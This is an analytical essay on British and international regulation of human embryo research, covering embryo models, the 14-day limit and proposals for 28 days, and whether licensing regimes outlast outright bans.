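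PET and Cambridge Reproduction replied that they would consider the longer-term proposals, but that their "immediate priority" was to establish the code's own governance (BioNews' *Governance and law reform proposals for stem cell-based embryo models*). Other scientists want looser limits. De Los Angeles, Bayne and colleagues (2026), in *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models*, propose ordinary oversight up to roughly the equivalent of day 28 and stricter oversight up to day 56. They would forbid anything that might enable a model to feel. If Britain adopted this, scientists could grow models to four times the 14-day limit for embryos.

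### Australia's decision to count some models as embryos

There is a strong case for treating the most complete models as embryos. If an embryo has special status because of its potential, which Thompson says was the Warnock Committee's view, a model with the same potential has the same claim to protection. It would also be strange to let scientists avoid the 14-day limit by building an embryo instead of fertilising an egg.

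Australia has taken this view of blastoids. Its law covers fertilised embryos and any other human entity, however it began, whose organised development could reach the primitive streak. In June 2020 a laboratory at Monash University in Melbourne told the licensing committee of the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) that it had made embryo-like structures from adult skin cells. The laboratory stopped making them in July, and in October the committee decided that they were embryos in law. The researchers published their earlier work in *Nature* in March 2021. None of the structures had developed beyond 11 days, according to NHMRC's *Regulation of research involving human embryos and embryo-like structures in Australia* (2023).

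The decision halted the work for 27 months, until Monash received a licence on 19 October 2022. Part of the delay arose because the committee had to write a new application form for embryos made without fertilisation. By 28 February 2026 the laboratory had made 37,017 of the 117,010 blastoids the licence allows, and had used some of them to start 46 lines of stem cells (NHMRC, 2026). Niakan's laboratory at the Crick received several hundred donated embryos over three years. The Monash figures seem at odds with the idea that embryos have special status, since a regulator that approves more than a hundred thousand under one licence is hardly weighing the loss of each.

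The licence nevertheless gave the committee control over the project. Its inspectors can visit, Monash must report every six months, and the 14-day limit applies to the models. Models do not always develop in the same order or at the same speed as embryos, so the committee measures the limit by stage of development instead of in days. This fits the biology better but gives up the simple count of days that Warnock defended.

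The committee judges each model separately. In 2023 it considered a gastruloid, a model of a slightly later stage that had the three basic layers of the body but lacked some of the supporting tissues an embryo needs. It decided that the gastruloid was not an embryo, so researchers can make it without an embryo licence, provided they do not derive the stem cells from embryos themselves (NHMRC). This fits the potential view, because a structure without those tissues could not become a baby. It is less satisfactory for people who worry mainly about suffering, because a model might in principle develop nerve tissue without having the cells that make a placenta. The Nuffield Council's proposed limit on pain and awareness would cover such a model, but a test based on completeness might not.

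Britain could reach Australia's position in two ways. A court could decide that a particular blastoid is a live human embryo, but it would have less guidance, because the British Act has no equivalent of the primitive streak test. Ministers could also use regulations under section 1(6) to add blastoids to the Act's definition of an embryo.

Eggs and sperm grown from stem cells raise a simpler legal question. Any embryo made from them would be an embryo under the Act, so the licence requirement and the 14-day limit would apply. No clinic could transfer it to a patient, because it would not be a permitted embryo. Ministers can also use regulations to bring the eggs and sperm within the Act. Here Parliament legislated before the science was ready, and treatment with such cells will stay illegal until Parliament passes another Act.

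### Who could settle the question

The Authority could extend its own reach when the Act's wording was open and it was prepared to defend its interpretation. It did so with hybrids, and earlier with tissue typing, in which a clinic tests embryos to find one whose umbilical cord blood could treat a sick brother or sister. Campaigners challenged a licence for this in court, and in April 2005 the House of Lords sided with the Authority. According to BioNews' *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means*, the Lords found that Parliament had created a regulator to make informed and fairly quick decisions about new techniques. Parliament could still revise the Authority's decisions, and in 2008 it wrote tissue typing into the Act but barred clinics from using it to find a donor for a whole organ.

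The courts ruled only when an opponent sued, so the timing of their decisions depended on campaigners. They could choose between two readings of the Act, but they could not write new rules. The law changed in November 2001 and again in January 2002. In 2003 the courts finally chose the reading that put cloned embryos under the Authority's licensing system, without setting any special limits on them.

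Only Parliament could create a new absolute prohibition, remove an old one or draw up separate rules for a new kind of entity. How quickly it acted depended mostly on how much its members agreed. Almost everyone opposed cloning babies, and Parliament banned it within three weeks of the High Court's ruling. Human-animal embryos divided opinion, and the new rules for them came into force almost three years after the applications.

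Parliament sometimes helped most by removing a restriction before it blocked any research. The original Act barred the Authority from licensing researchers to alter the genes of an embryo's cells unless regulations allowed it, and ministers never made such regulations. The 2008 Act removed this restriction for research, several years before anyone used CRISPR to edit a human embryo. When Niakan applied in 2015, the Authority could therefore judge her project by its ordinary tests, and it decided within months, without a court case or a vote in Parliament.

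Embryo models fit none of these routes well. The Authority cannot license them on the usual reading of the Act, and nobody has yet asked a British court to adopt a different one. Ministers could act quickly under section 1(6), but the full embryo rules would normally then apply, whether or not they suited a cluster of reprogrammed skin cells. The lighter, more specific regime that the Nuffield Council wants would need a new Act.

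## Has the 14-day limit held, and should it move?

Embryo models raise doubts about what the 1990 Act covers, but the Act's 14-day limit has always been clear. Parliament kept the limit when it overhauled the law in 2008 and has not changed it since. For most of the time since 1990, scientists could not keep embryos alive long enough to reach it. Now that they can get close, the Authority has asked Parliament to extend it to 28 days.

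### A limit nobody could reach

In 1990 laboratories could keep a human embryo alive for only five or six days, according to the ethics briefing in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). Culture methods have improved, and clinics now routinely keep embryos for up to a week. But an embryo starts to burrow into the lining of the uterus on about the sixth or seventh day, and for decades nobody could reproduce that step in a dish. The Council wrote in its report of a 2017 workshop that for over 25 years there had been no scientific prospect of growing embryos past the limit.

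A researcher who obeyed the limit in 2005 therefore gave up nothing. The limit still reassured the public that research would stop somewhere. But the fact that researchers kept to it up to 2016 is poor evidence that it could hold back scientists who had a reason to go further.

### The experiments of 2016

In 2016 two teams, one at the University of Cambridge and one at Rockefeller University in New York, grew human embryos donated by IVF patients through the implantation stage in the laboratory. They removed the shell around each embryo, let it attach to the bottom of a dish as it would to the wall of the uterus, and fed it with fluids that the Cambridge group had developed for mouse embryos. Although the dish contained no tissue from a mother, the embryos sorted their cells into the groups that form the body, the yolk sac and the placenta. Both teams concluded that an embryo at this stage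 can organise itself without signals from the uterus.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says in its science briefing that these embryos reached 12 to 13 days, but in its ethics briefing that they reached 14. The teams stopped because of the limit. Marta Shahbazi, the first author of the Cambridge paper, later ran her own laboratory and joined the group that oversaw the Council's public dialogue on the limit. She died in 2026, and Norcross and Starr (2026), in *A tribute to Dr Marta Shahbazi (1985-2026)*, praised her contribution to research on human embryos.

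Culture methods have improved since then. Embryos reportedly survive and develop better in three-dimensional cultures. Some teams add cells from the lining of the womb, and others build small structures that copy how those cells are arranged. Two groups have kept monkey embryos alive to about 27 days, though not yet reliably. Human embryos implant and develop differently, so the same methods may not work for them.

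It is probably possible to culture human embryos beyond the limit, but nobody has shown it, although a PoliticsHome article about the Council's review states that it has become possible. The Council's reviewers looked for studies that had passed 14 days in countries where the law might allow it and found none, so nobody knows how much research the limit prevents. To grow a human embryo past the stage the monkey embryos reached, scientists would probably need substitutes for the placenta and the umbilical cord.

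### The calls for 28 days

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, the scientists' own professional body, was the first to change its position. Its 2016 guidelines prohibited growing embryos past 14 days. Its 2021 guidelines dropped that ban, only five years after the first experiments that came near the limit. They proposed that specialist committees should judge such projects case by case, where the law allowed it and the public supported it. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the change had no direct effect in Britain.

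The Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended a 28-day limit in 2023. BioNews' *Health Council of the Netherlands recommends doubling the 14-day limit* describes the council's conditions. Research would be allowed only if it served a clear and justifiable interest, no other method was available, and a national committee reviewed each project.

The Authority published its own proposals that November in *Modernising Fertility Law*. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Fertility* (2025), the document made 15 recommendations under four themes. Most concerned patients, donors and clinics. On science, the Authority asked for a more flexible Act that could accommodate new techniques. It said the 14-day limit might change but did not yet propose a new one.

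The Authority also wanted patients to be able to donate embryos to research in general. The Act's wording seems to allow this, but in practice patients can donate only to a named project with links to their clinic. Only 12 clinics, about a tenth of the total, actively recruit donors. Baroness Deech told the Lords of a suggestion for a national bank of embryos for research.

A year later the Authority recommended a specific limit of 28 days. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced this at a conference held by the research charity PET. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports his reason, that research after 14 days would lead to "different insights" into early development. The regulator was now advocating a change it could not make itself, because only a new Act can lengthen the limit.

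### The Nuffield Council's review

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics began a review of the limit in early 2025, with a grant from Wellcome, a charity that funds medical research. It is collecting evidence for Parliament and ministers on the science, the ethics and public opinion, and a working group chaired by Sarah Devaney will then compare the options. The Council said in a briefing for peers that it did not aim to advocate a particular outcome, so ministers may still have to choose between the options themselves.

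The project questions for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule* describe the public dialogue, which had two parts. For the first, the Council planned workshops, interviews and drop-in sessions with about 200 people, many of them from groups that medical research tends to leave out. The second was a citizens' summit of more than 100 people, announced in the Council's *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026). The polling company Ipsos was to select them from a panel of 25,000 and pay each £540 for several sessions online and in person. The organisers did not ask anyone to vote, because they wanted to learn what people valued and why.

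The only published signs of the results are in the minutes of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026), held on 28 April. Ipsos reported "strong alignment in values and principles" between the two parts of the dialogue, but the minutes do not record what those values were. Group members asked whether people had changed their minds during the dialogue, and advised Ipsos to include the views of those who wanted a limit below 14 days, or none at all.

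The Nuffield Council on Bioethics first planned to publish everything in the summer of 2026, then postponed it to the autumn, when both reports would come out on the same day. Neither seems to have appeared by early December. On 3 December the Council updated a web page that presents three possible approaches to the limit through nine short audio dramas. In one, a father and daughter disagree about embryo research and the part their Christian faith should play. The Council asks listeners what they think but gives no findings on the page.

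Older evidence suggests that the public is open to a longer limit. In a YouGov poll for the BBC in 2017, 48 per cent of 1,740 people favoured allowing research up to 28 days, 19 per cent wanted to keep the 14-day limit, 10 per cent wanted to ban embryo research, and 23 per cent did not know. In 2023 the Human Developmental Biology Initiative published the results of a public dialogue it had commissioned with a government-funded programme. Participants were generally open to a modest extension, especially for research on miscarriage, but worried about slippery slopes and misuse.

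Both findings need some caution. Nearly a quarter of the people polled had no opinion, and HDBI is a research programme whose scientists study early human development, so it had an interest in the answer. The Council has less of a stake in the answer and its summit is larger, so the delay in publishing the summit's results is a loss to the debate.

### The case for 28 days

The main scientific argument for extending the limit is based on a gap in what researchers can observe. They can study donated embryos until day 14, and tissue from miscarriages and terminations from about day 28. Between those dates, a period they call the "black box" of human development, they depend on animals, models and old specimens.

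In those two weeks, the embryo forms the three layers of cells from which all its organs grow, a process called gastrulation, and its heart starts to beat. Towards the end of the fourth week, the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes, and if it does not close properly the child may have spina bifida. Scientists think errors at this stage also cause some miscarriages and heart defects. They hope that watching the process would help them prevent or treat these conditions and make IVF succeed more often.

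The alternatives to growing embryos past 14 days all have weaknesses. Scientists defined the 23 stages of the first eight weeks using the Carnegie Collection in the United States, the best-known collection of preserved human embryos, which dates from the late nineteenth century. But its specimens cannot show an embryo changing, and the collectors obtained many of them in ways that would now be unethical. Stem cell-based embryo models can already imitate parts of an embryo of 18 to 21 days, but they usually lack the region where the brain develops. Scientists also cannot be sure how good the models are without real embryos to compare them with, so the limit on embryos restricts what they can learn from models too.

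PET adds that a longer limit would get more out of each donated embryo. Patients donated about 17,000 embryos to research in 2004 but only 675 in 2019. A busy laboratory may use around 300 a year, and many embryos do not survive freezing and thawing. But the shortage also weakens the case for change. Few embryos are likely to survive in a dish to day 14, and fewer still to day 28, so each result from the fourth week might require dozens of embryos. Making it easier for patients to donate could well help researchers sooner than a longer limit would.

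Medical benefit is also less certain than campaigners sometimes suggest. The 2017 workshop found no significant grounds for expecting rapid progress from longer culture. Critics such as Blackshaw and Rodger, whose 2021 paper the Council cites, point out that scientists have only been able to study the second week since 2016 and have much left to learn from it. If an embryo in a dish develops abnormally on day 20, a researcher also cannot easily tell whether the embryo or the culture conditions caused the problem. This difficulty may shrink as culture methods improve, but scientists could work on it with monkey embryos before the law on human embryos changes.

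### The case for staying at 14

Many religious objections apply to the research itself, not only its length. One prominent Christian view holds that an embryo deserves protection from conception, and people who believe this would see a 28-day limit as adding to a wrong that the law already permits. Other traditions might accept more than 14 days. Jewish teaching gives full moral status only at birth and treats the fortieth day as important, when many believe the soul first becomes present. Many Islamic scholars place the arrival of the soul between 40 and 120 days. The Council warns against reading either tradition as a general approval of research before day 40, because scholars within each disagree and many ask what the research is for.

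The Bishop of Chelmsford defends the 14-day limit because, in her view, an embryo becomes a definite individual once it can no longer split into twins. She told the Lords that "individuation and identity are significant to moral status". She recognised that research up to 28 days might lead to treatments, but on her view an embryo has become a single human individual by day 20, as it had not by day 10.

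Supporters of a longer limit can answer that the ability to feel matters more than individuality. The Warnock Committee considered both. A four-week embryo is a few millimetres long, with the first outline of a nervous system, and almost certainly cannot feel anything. But this argument would justify a limit well beyond 28 days, since nobody thinks feeling begins that early. Scientists chose day 28 mainly because tissue becomes available from other sources around then. That is a sensible reason for researchers to want a 28-day limit, but it does not give day 28 the moral meaning that many people find in the primitive streak.

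Opponents also object to the timing. The limit prevented no experiments for 25 years, and calls to extend it began within months of the first one it did prevent. They argue that a limit that moves as soon as it stops somebody was never really a limit. In 1990 several MPs predicted that this would happen, while supporters of research could point to the limit as proof that science would accept a boundary. Extending it, even by a few days, might convince people that those MPs were right and make them doubt the next promise.

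The usual reply is that the number was always a practical choice. According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, Warnock admitted that it was arbitrary, though not "in the sense that we drew it out of a hat". The article reports a British bioethicist's argument that the limit should change because knowledge and technology had advanced. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* (Appleby and Bredenoord, 2018) praises the limit as a "shining example" of science policymaking but asks whether it should now be longer. The bioethicist Sarah Chan has compared it to a fence, where society stops to look at new developments before deciding whether to go on.

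This reply explains why Parliament might have chosen another number in 1990. It does not show that Parliament should change the number now, because people can come to rely on a limit even if a committee picked it for convenience. Chan's comparison is more useful, but such a fence works only if people who stop at it sometimes turn back. The 2017 workshop is some evidence that they can, since it met a year after the experiments, when scientists were most excited about them, and did not find a strong case for change.

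The Council also considers how an extension might affect other countries. Several have copied the British limit, and some might copy an extension without holding a public debate of their own. A British minister probably wouldn't keep the limit because of this risk alone, but it strengthens the case for deciding slowly.

Extending the limit to 28 days would not necessarily lead to further extensions. The scientific case for a longer limit weakens after day 28, because researchers can in principle study donated tissue instead. But such tissue is hard to get and shows only what an embryo looked like when it died, so scientists who wanted to watch embryos develop in the fifth week could repeat most of the arguments they now make about the third and fourth.

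### No time in Parliament

The government has not taken a side. When a peer asked in July 2025 what it made of the Authority's recommendation, Baroness Merron, a health minister, replied that her department had "no current plans to extend the 14-day limit" (Parallel Parliament). In January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2026), she said the government was still discussing with the Authority what it wanted changed in the law.

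On 4 June 2026 the Lords debated whether fertility law was adequate. Peers talked mostly about clinics, surrogacy and the cost of IVF, and Hansard records only Deech and the Bishop of Chelmsford discussing the 14-day limit. Deech asked for a select committee and a draft bill, and suggested that even a limited reform should let ministers extend the limit by regulations. Baroness Pidgeon asked when the government would respond in full to the Authority's proposals, by then more than two years old.

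Baroness Blake replied for the government that the programme for the parliamentary session that had just begun was "very full", and that ministers could not pursue reform of the Act before the session ended. They were considering options for legislation if time allowed, possibly including a select committee. She did not mention the 14-day limit.

Little has changed since. On 1 July ministers told the Lords that they were considering a range of reforms to fertility regulation, according to Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment* (2026), but they were answering a question about unproven extras that clinics sell to patients. A Regulating for Growth Bill is another possible route. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 May 2026* (2026) record the chief executive telling members that parts of the bill could help regulators, but the minutes do not connect it with embryo research.

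The Authority has therefore spent two years enforcing a limit that it wants Parliament to double. If Parliament had let the Authority set the limit, as it lets the Authority judge each project, the Authority could have changed it by rewriting its own rules, without a bill, a minister willing to introduce one or a majority in both Houses. It might have been more cautious, though, because it would have had to answer for the change rather than only recommend it.

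Parliament has not voted on a 28-day limit. Ministers have little to gain from holding a vote, because a bill would take up time they want for other things and reopen an argument that has split every party since the 1980s. Even Deech, who wants reform, warned that legislators might "pile in with restrictions". The same delay has held up the Authority's requests for powers to fine and for simpler consent, even though almost nobody in the June debate opposed them. The limit has lasted since 2024 partly because any part of the Act is hard to change, and that difficulty would have preserved a bad rule just as well.

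Deech's suggestion would make the limit much easier to move. Ministers could extend it with a single vote in each House, as they did to allow mitochondrial donation. Unless Parliament capped the power at 28 days, they could use it again when experiments reached the new limit. Ministers would first need a new Act to give them this power. Deech told the Lords that a select committee and a draft bill might well take some years, so the limit will probably stay at 14 days for the rest of the decade, whatever the Nuffield Council concludes.

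## Do licensed limits last longer than bans?

The 14-day limit has been in force for 35 years, and admirers of the British system give much of the credit to the licensing around it. In *Regulate to Innovate*, Devaney (2026) attributes the 1990 Act's long survival to a regulator with decades of experience, guidance for scientists, criminal penalties for the worst breaches, and amendments when the science advanced. Devaney, who chairs the Nuffield Council's working group on the limit, does not compare Britain with other countries, some of which have banned embryo research for about as long.

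### A claim and three measures

Put precisely, the claim is that a legal restraint on a contested kind of research lasts longer if the law lets a regulator license some of the research within fixed limits than if the law forbids all of it. "Lasts" needs a definition, because a rule can stay on the statute book while scientists ignore it or legislators fill it with exceptions. Durability here means how long a restraint stays in force, is obeyed and keeps its purpose while pressure to break it grows. It has three rough measures:

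- years in force, from the day the rule took effect until its repeal or until 2026
- known breaches, meaning cases in which somebody did what the rule forbids and the public found out
- loosening, meaning what the law now allows that the original rule did not

Each of the three measures can mislead. A rule can look strong because it has lasted many years when nobody wanted to break it, as with the 14-day limit until 2016. The number of known breaches depends on how hard anyone looks for them. Loosening is the hardest to score, because the 2001 regulations opened a whole field of stem cell research and the 2015 regulations affected one clinic, yet each counts as one step. None of the measures accounts for the pressure on a rule, which differs greatly between countries.

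| Regime | Years in force | Known breaches | Loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: licensing within absolute prohibitions | 35 | None of the 14-day limit | More research purposes in 2001; human-animal embryos and gene editing in 2008; mitochondrial donation in 2015 |
| Germany: ban on destructive research | 35 | None in research | Imported stem cells in 2002, with a later cut-off date from 2008; embryo testing in 2011 |
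| Italy: ban on destructive research | 22 | None in research | None for research; courts struck down several limits on treatment |
| France: ban on embryo research | 19 (1994–2013) | None known | Temporary exceptions from 2004; repealed in 2013 |
| France: authorisation | 13 | One trial, which the courts ruled illegal | Easier rules in 2021; 21 days now proposed |
| United States: bar on federal funding | 30 | One researcher, in the 1990s | Funding for work on stem cell lines from 2001, widened in 2009 |
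| United States: bar on reviewing inherited genetic changes | Almost 11 | One clinic avoided it by going to Mexico | None |
| Australia: licensing within prohibitions | Almost 24 | No deliberate breach | Cloned embryos in 2006; mitochondrial donation in 2022 |
| Netherlands: ban on creating embryos for research | 24 | None known | Both houses of parliament have voted to lift it |
| China: ministry rules against editing embryos for pregnancy | 17 (2003–2021) | Three children born | None; a criminal ban followed in 2021 |

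The table provides little evidence that licensed limits last longer than bans. The German ban is slightly older than the British licensing system, and its central rule has changed less.

### Two bans that held

Germany's Embryo Protection Act took effect on 1 January 1991, seven months before the Authority began work. It forbids using an embryo for any purpose other than its own preservation, and fertilising an egg except to make the woman who produced it pregnant. Either offence carries up to three years in prison. No regulator can license an exception. In 2021 the national academy of sciences called for research on spare embryos, but the ban was still in place in 2025.

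German scientists still wanted embryonic stem cells. A second law, passed in 2002, let them import cell lines that had existed before 1 January 2002, with official approval for each project. The cutoff was meant to ensure that German demand could not cause anyone to destroy another embryo. But many of the early lines had grown on mouse cells and were unsuitable for work on treatments. In April 2008 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted by 346 to 228 to move the cutoff to 1 May 2007.

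Supporters promised that the date would move only once. Opponents replied that foreign laboratories could now expect another move, so the date would no longer prevent German demand from encouraging the destruction of embryos. Their reasoning was sound, but the Bundestag had not moved the date again 17 years later.

The ban also gave way on embryo testing. A Berlin doctor who had tested embryos for inherited disease reported himself to prosecutors to find out whether he had committed a crime. The Federal Court of Justice upheld his acquittal in 2010, and the next year the Bundestag allowed the test when parents risk passing on a serious disease or losing the pregnancy.

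Italy's law of 2004 was among the strictest in Europe. Clinics could create no more than three embryos at a time and had to transfer them all at once. The law banned donor eggs and sperm. It also forbade research on an embryo unless the research was for that embryo's own benefit, with a penalty of two to six years in prison. In 2005 opponents forced a referendum on parts of the law, but only about a quarter of voters took part, too few for the result to count.

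Italy's Constitutional Court then overturned much of what the referendum had left in place. It struck down the three-embryo rule in 2009 and the ban on donor eggs and sperm in 2014. In 2015 it opened IVF and embryo testing to fertile couples who carry serious inherited diseases.

Italy's ban on embryo research survived two challenges. Adelina Parrillo, whose partner had died in a bomb attack in Iraq, wanted to donate their five frozen embryos to research. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 16 votes to one that Italy could refuse her, because European countries disagreed widely on the question. The next year Italy's Constitutional Court declined to strike down the ban and left the matter to parliament, which has not acted.

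The same parliament passed both halves of the Italian law at the same time, and the same courts judged them. They probably fared differently because they affected different people. The limits on treatment harmed couples who wanted children and could show a judge what the law had done to them. The research ban mostly frustrated scientists, who could still import stem cell lines from countries with looser rules.

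### France, from ban to authorisation

France banned experiments on embryos in its first bioethics law, passed in 1994, and then lifted the ban in stages. In 2004 parliament kept the ban but added a five-year exception. Burgermeister, in *France green lights stem cells*, reported that the research had to aim at treatments for serious disease, and that the health minister approved the first imports of cell lines that October. Parliament renewed the arrangement in 2011 and removed the ban altogether in 2013. Alliance VITA, a group that campaigns against embryo research, describes this as a steady weakening of protection for the embryo, which seems accurate whether or not the outcome was good.

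French researchers now need permission from the Agence de la biomédecine, a public body whose role is much like the Authority's. According to the agency's *Legal framework*, a project must be scientifically relevant, have a medical purpose or improve knowledge of human biology, and respect ethical principles. A 2021 law loosened the rules again. *The French bioethics reform* finds that this law made research on embryos and stem cells considerably easier, partly in response to CRISPR. But the same law also wrote a 14-day limit into French legislation. A US federal ethics board had proposed that limit in 1979, five years before Warnock.

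That limit may not last long. The 2021 law required parliament's office for science and technology to evaluate it. The office's report, *L'évaluation de l'application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (Leseul, Berthet and colleagues, June 2026), recommends allowing research between the 15th and 21st days, step by step and by exception. It also recommends a legal limit of 21 days for growing stem cell-based embryo models. It would keep the ban on creating embryos for research, which France accepted when it ratified a European convention on biomedicine. Parliament plans its next revision of the law for 2028.

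France reviews its bioethics law on a timetable, and each revision since 1994 has made embryo research easier. Britain has no timetable and has overhauled its Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act once. Regular review lets legislators correct mistakes, but it also gives people who want looser rules a set date to campaign for them.

In France, a ban was breached openly. French law forbids clinics to count an embryo's chromosomes before transfer, a test that some doctors think reduces miscarriage. According to Leseul and colleagues, parliament kept the ban in 2021 partly because solid studies were lacking. Researchers had received authorisation in 2020 for a clinical trial that might have provided that evidence, but a court stopped it in 2024 because the law did not allow the test. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, confirmed on 25 November 2026 that the trial had been illegal,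 as a lawyer for the anti-abortion Fondation Jérôme Lejeune explains in Gènéthique's *Le Conseil d’Etat confirme l’illégalité d’un essai sur le DPI-A* (2026).

A week later, on 2 December, deputies voted at first reading to allow the test in some cases (Claereboudt, 2026, *PMA : les députés votent l'autorisation du diagnostic préimplantatoire des aneuploïdies*). The ruling enforced the ban, but the ban may not last much longer, though the bill still has to pass the Senate.

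### Federal money in the United States

The United States has no federal law against embryo research. Since 1996, Congress has used a clause in the annual budget, known as the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, to bar the health department from paying for research that creates or destroys embryos. Privately funded laboratories can do any embryo research their state permits. In the one well-known breach, a geneticist used federal resources to test embryos, and the National Institutes of Health cut its ties with the researcher in the 1990s.

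Government lawyers narrowed the clause in 1999 by deciding that it did not cover stem cells if the government had not paid to derive them. In 2001 President Bush agreed to fund work only on stem cell lines that already existed on 9 August that year. President Obama dropped this cut-off in 2009, after less than eight years. The first German cut-off lasted about six. Both dates protected embryos only by making scientists depend on an ageing stock of cells, so pressure to move the dates grew every year.

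A second clause, from December 2015, stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would use embryos with inheritable genetic changes. It covers mitochondrial donation as well as gene editing. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of its draft budget, but the full committee put it back within weeks. John Zhang had already shown that the clause could be avoided by going to Mexico for the embryo transfer. Other companies may also go abroad, since several American start-ups were raising money for embryo editing by 2025.

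Congress has to renew both clauses every year, and it has kept doing so. The renewals are weaker evidence of support than they seem, because members vote on the whole budget and very rarely on the clauses themselves. Like the British limit, the clauses have lasted partly because few politicians want a separate fight over them. No American regulator can examine a proposal for inherited genetic change, set conditions for it or refuse it for stated reasons.

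### Licensing in Australia and the Netherlands

Australia passed two laws in 2002. One banned several practices, including every kind of human cloning, and the other let a committee license research on spare IVF embryos. The laws required an independent review after three years, and the reviewers recommended allowing cloned embryos for research. Parliament agreed in December 2006, after the Senate had passed the bill by only two votes. Fertilising an egg purely for research remained a crime.

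A second review, in 2011, led to no important change. In 2022 Australia's Parliament loosened the law again, allowing mitochondrial donation under an Act named after Maeve Hood, a girl with Leigh syndrome. The Act is more cautious than British law in that it provides for a clinical trial first, and clinics cannot offer the treatment routinely until ministers make further regulations. Lawmakers had watched the work in Newcastle for several years, so they could write this caution into the Act instead of leaving it to a regulator.

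The same Australian committee also extended its authority by deciding that some embryo models count as embryos. Australia's licensing system has therefore become more permissive while also covering more research, and counting only the steps that loosened it misses the wider coverage.

The Netherlands has allowed approved research on spare embryos since 2002 but banned creating embryos for research. Darroch's *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research* (2026) reports that the Dutch Senate voted to lift that ban in November 2026, by 38 votes to 35. Scientists had argued that they needed newly fertilised embryos to study the earliest stages of development. Ilse Bezaan, a senator for the far-right PVV, said the country should not "open the door to a sliding scale". The lower house had approved the bill the previous December, according to Gènéthique's *Pays-Bas : le Sénat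 approuve la création d’embryons pour la recherche* (2026).

Opponents can fairly say that the creation of embryos followed the approval of research on spare embryos. But it took 24 years, and the bill would have failed if two senators had changed sides.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. To try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had, he used CRISPR to edit CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus commonly uses to enter cells. Clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, so the girls did not need the edit to avoid infection at conception. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and one twin kept a working copy of the gene. A third child with edited genes was born to another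 couple in 2019.

Chinese rules already forbade this. In 2003 the health ministry banned clinics from altering the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy, and separate guidelines set a 14-day limit for research. But these were ministry rules with weak penalties, and no criminal offence covered this act. Provincial investigators found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of the fathers, because clinics could not treat men with HIV. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine without a licence.

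Several foreign scientists had known of his plans. Some later said they had advised him against going ahead, but none raised the alarm in public. In Britain a worried colleague could have told the Authority. There was an international norm against edited babies, but no obvious person to whom a scientist could report a breach.

China then made breaking the ban a crime. Since March 2021, implanting an edited or cloned embryo in a person or an animal has carried up to three years in prison, or up to seven in the worst cases. Guidelines issued in 2024 ruled out clinical research on inherited editing for the time being. No further births of gene-edited babies have come to light. Japan's parliament also passed a law on 17 July 2026 to prevent the birth of gene-edited "designer babies", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026).

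The Chinese case is evidence against weak bans more than against bans in general. Britain also bans the creation of edited babies, with a maximum sentence of ten years and a regulator that keeps records of every IVF cycle. He Jiankui would have had to deceive many more people to do the same in London, though the British embryologist jailed in 2003 did deceive his patients about their treatment.

### Why licensing might hold better

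One argument for licensing is that researchers who can apply for permission have less reason to work in secret, move abroad or campaign for the law's repeal. Kathy Niakan's gene-editing project fits this well, because she could apply openly and got a decision within months. The French trial shows a problem that a ban can cause. Parliament kept the screening ban partly because evidence was lacking, but the ban prevented researchers from collecting it, and Leseul and colleagues found the evidence still missing five years later. They propose allowing the test in clinical trials for a limited period, which amounts to licensing it.

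But a lawful route relieves pressure only on the work it covers. He Jiankui could have edited embryos for research under Chinese rules, as other Chinese teams had done since 2015, but he wanted to produce a baby from an edited embryo, which no British licence covers either. The German and Italian bans have lasted with few breaches even though they offer no lawful route, perhaps because foreign laboratories provide one. If every country had copied Germany in 1990, there would have been no new stem cell lines to import, and German scientists would have had a stronger reason to fight the ban at home.

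Licensing might also turn scientists into defenders of the rules, because they benefit from public trust and could all lose their licences over one scandal. British scientists have often supported regulation, setting up a voluntary licensing body in 1985 and writing their own code for embryo models in 2024. Danielle Hamm, director of the Nuffield Council, praised the British framework as "strict yet permissive" in The House's *We're reviewing the 14-day limit on human embryo research*. She also warned that Britain could lose its scientific lead without reform.

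Her article shows that this loyalty has limits. Scientists defend the system that lets them work, but many want its outer limit moved now that they can reach it. The international stem cell society's change of position in 2021 fits this pattern. Licensing seems to build support for regulation in general much more than for any particular rule.

A third argument is that a regulator learns from what it sees and can tighten or relax its conditions before a crisis forces Parliament to act. The best example is mitochondrial donation, which the Authority introduced one patient at a time. Australian legislators also learned from the work in Newcastle. But learning helps only if the regulator has the power to act on it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023) describes the Authority's ratings of the unproven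 extras that fertility clinics sell. Some clinics still routinely offer red-rated treatments, and the Authority cannot stop them if they have warned the patient about the risks.

### Why licensing might hold worse

The usual objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to see matters as the people it regulates do. The Authority draws its experts from a small field and now advocates the 28-day limit that scientists want, but it has a lay majority and cannot grant the extension itself, both of which are evidence against capture. The comparison with France weakens the objection further, because deputies and senators there proposed going beyond 14 days for reasons much like the Authority's. The scientific case may have persuaded both the French politicians and the Authority, but it is also possible that both heard mostly from scientists.

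The French screening trial is closer to a case of an official body bending a ban, since researchers had authorisation for work that the courts found illegal. A campaigning foundation and its lawyers did more to enforce the law than the authorisation system did. Opponents of embryo research in Britain have also used the courts to test the limits of the Authority's powers, and their lawsuits have been a useful check even when they lost.

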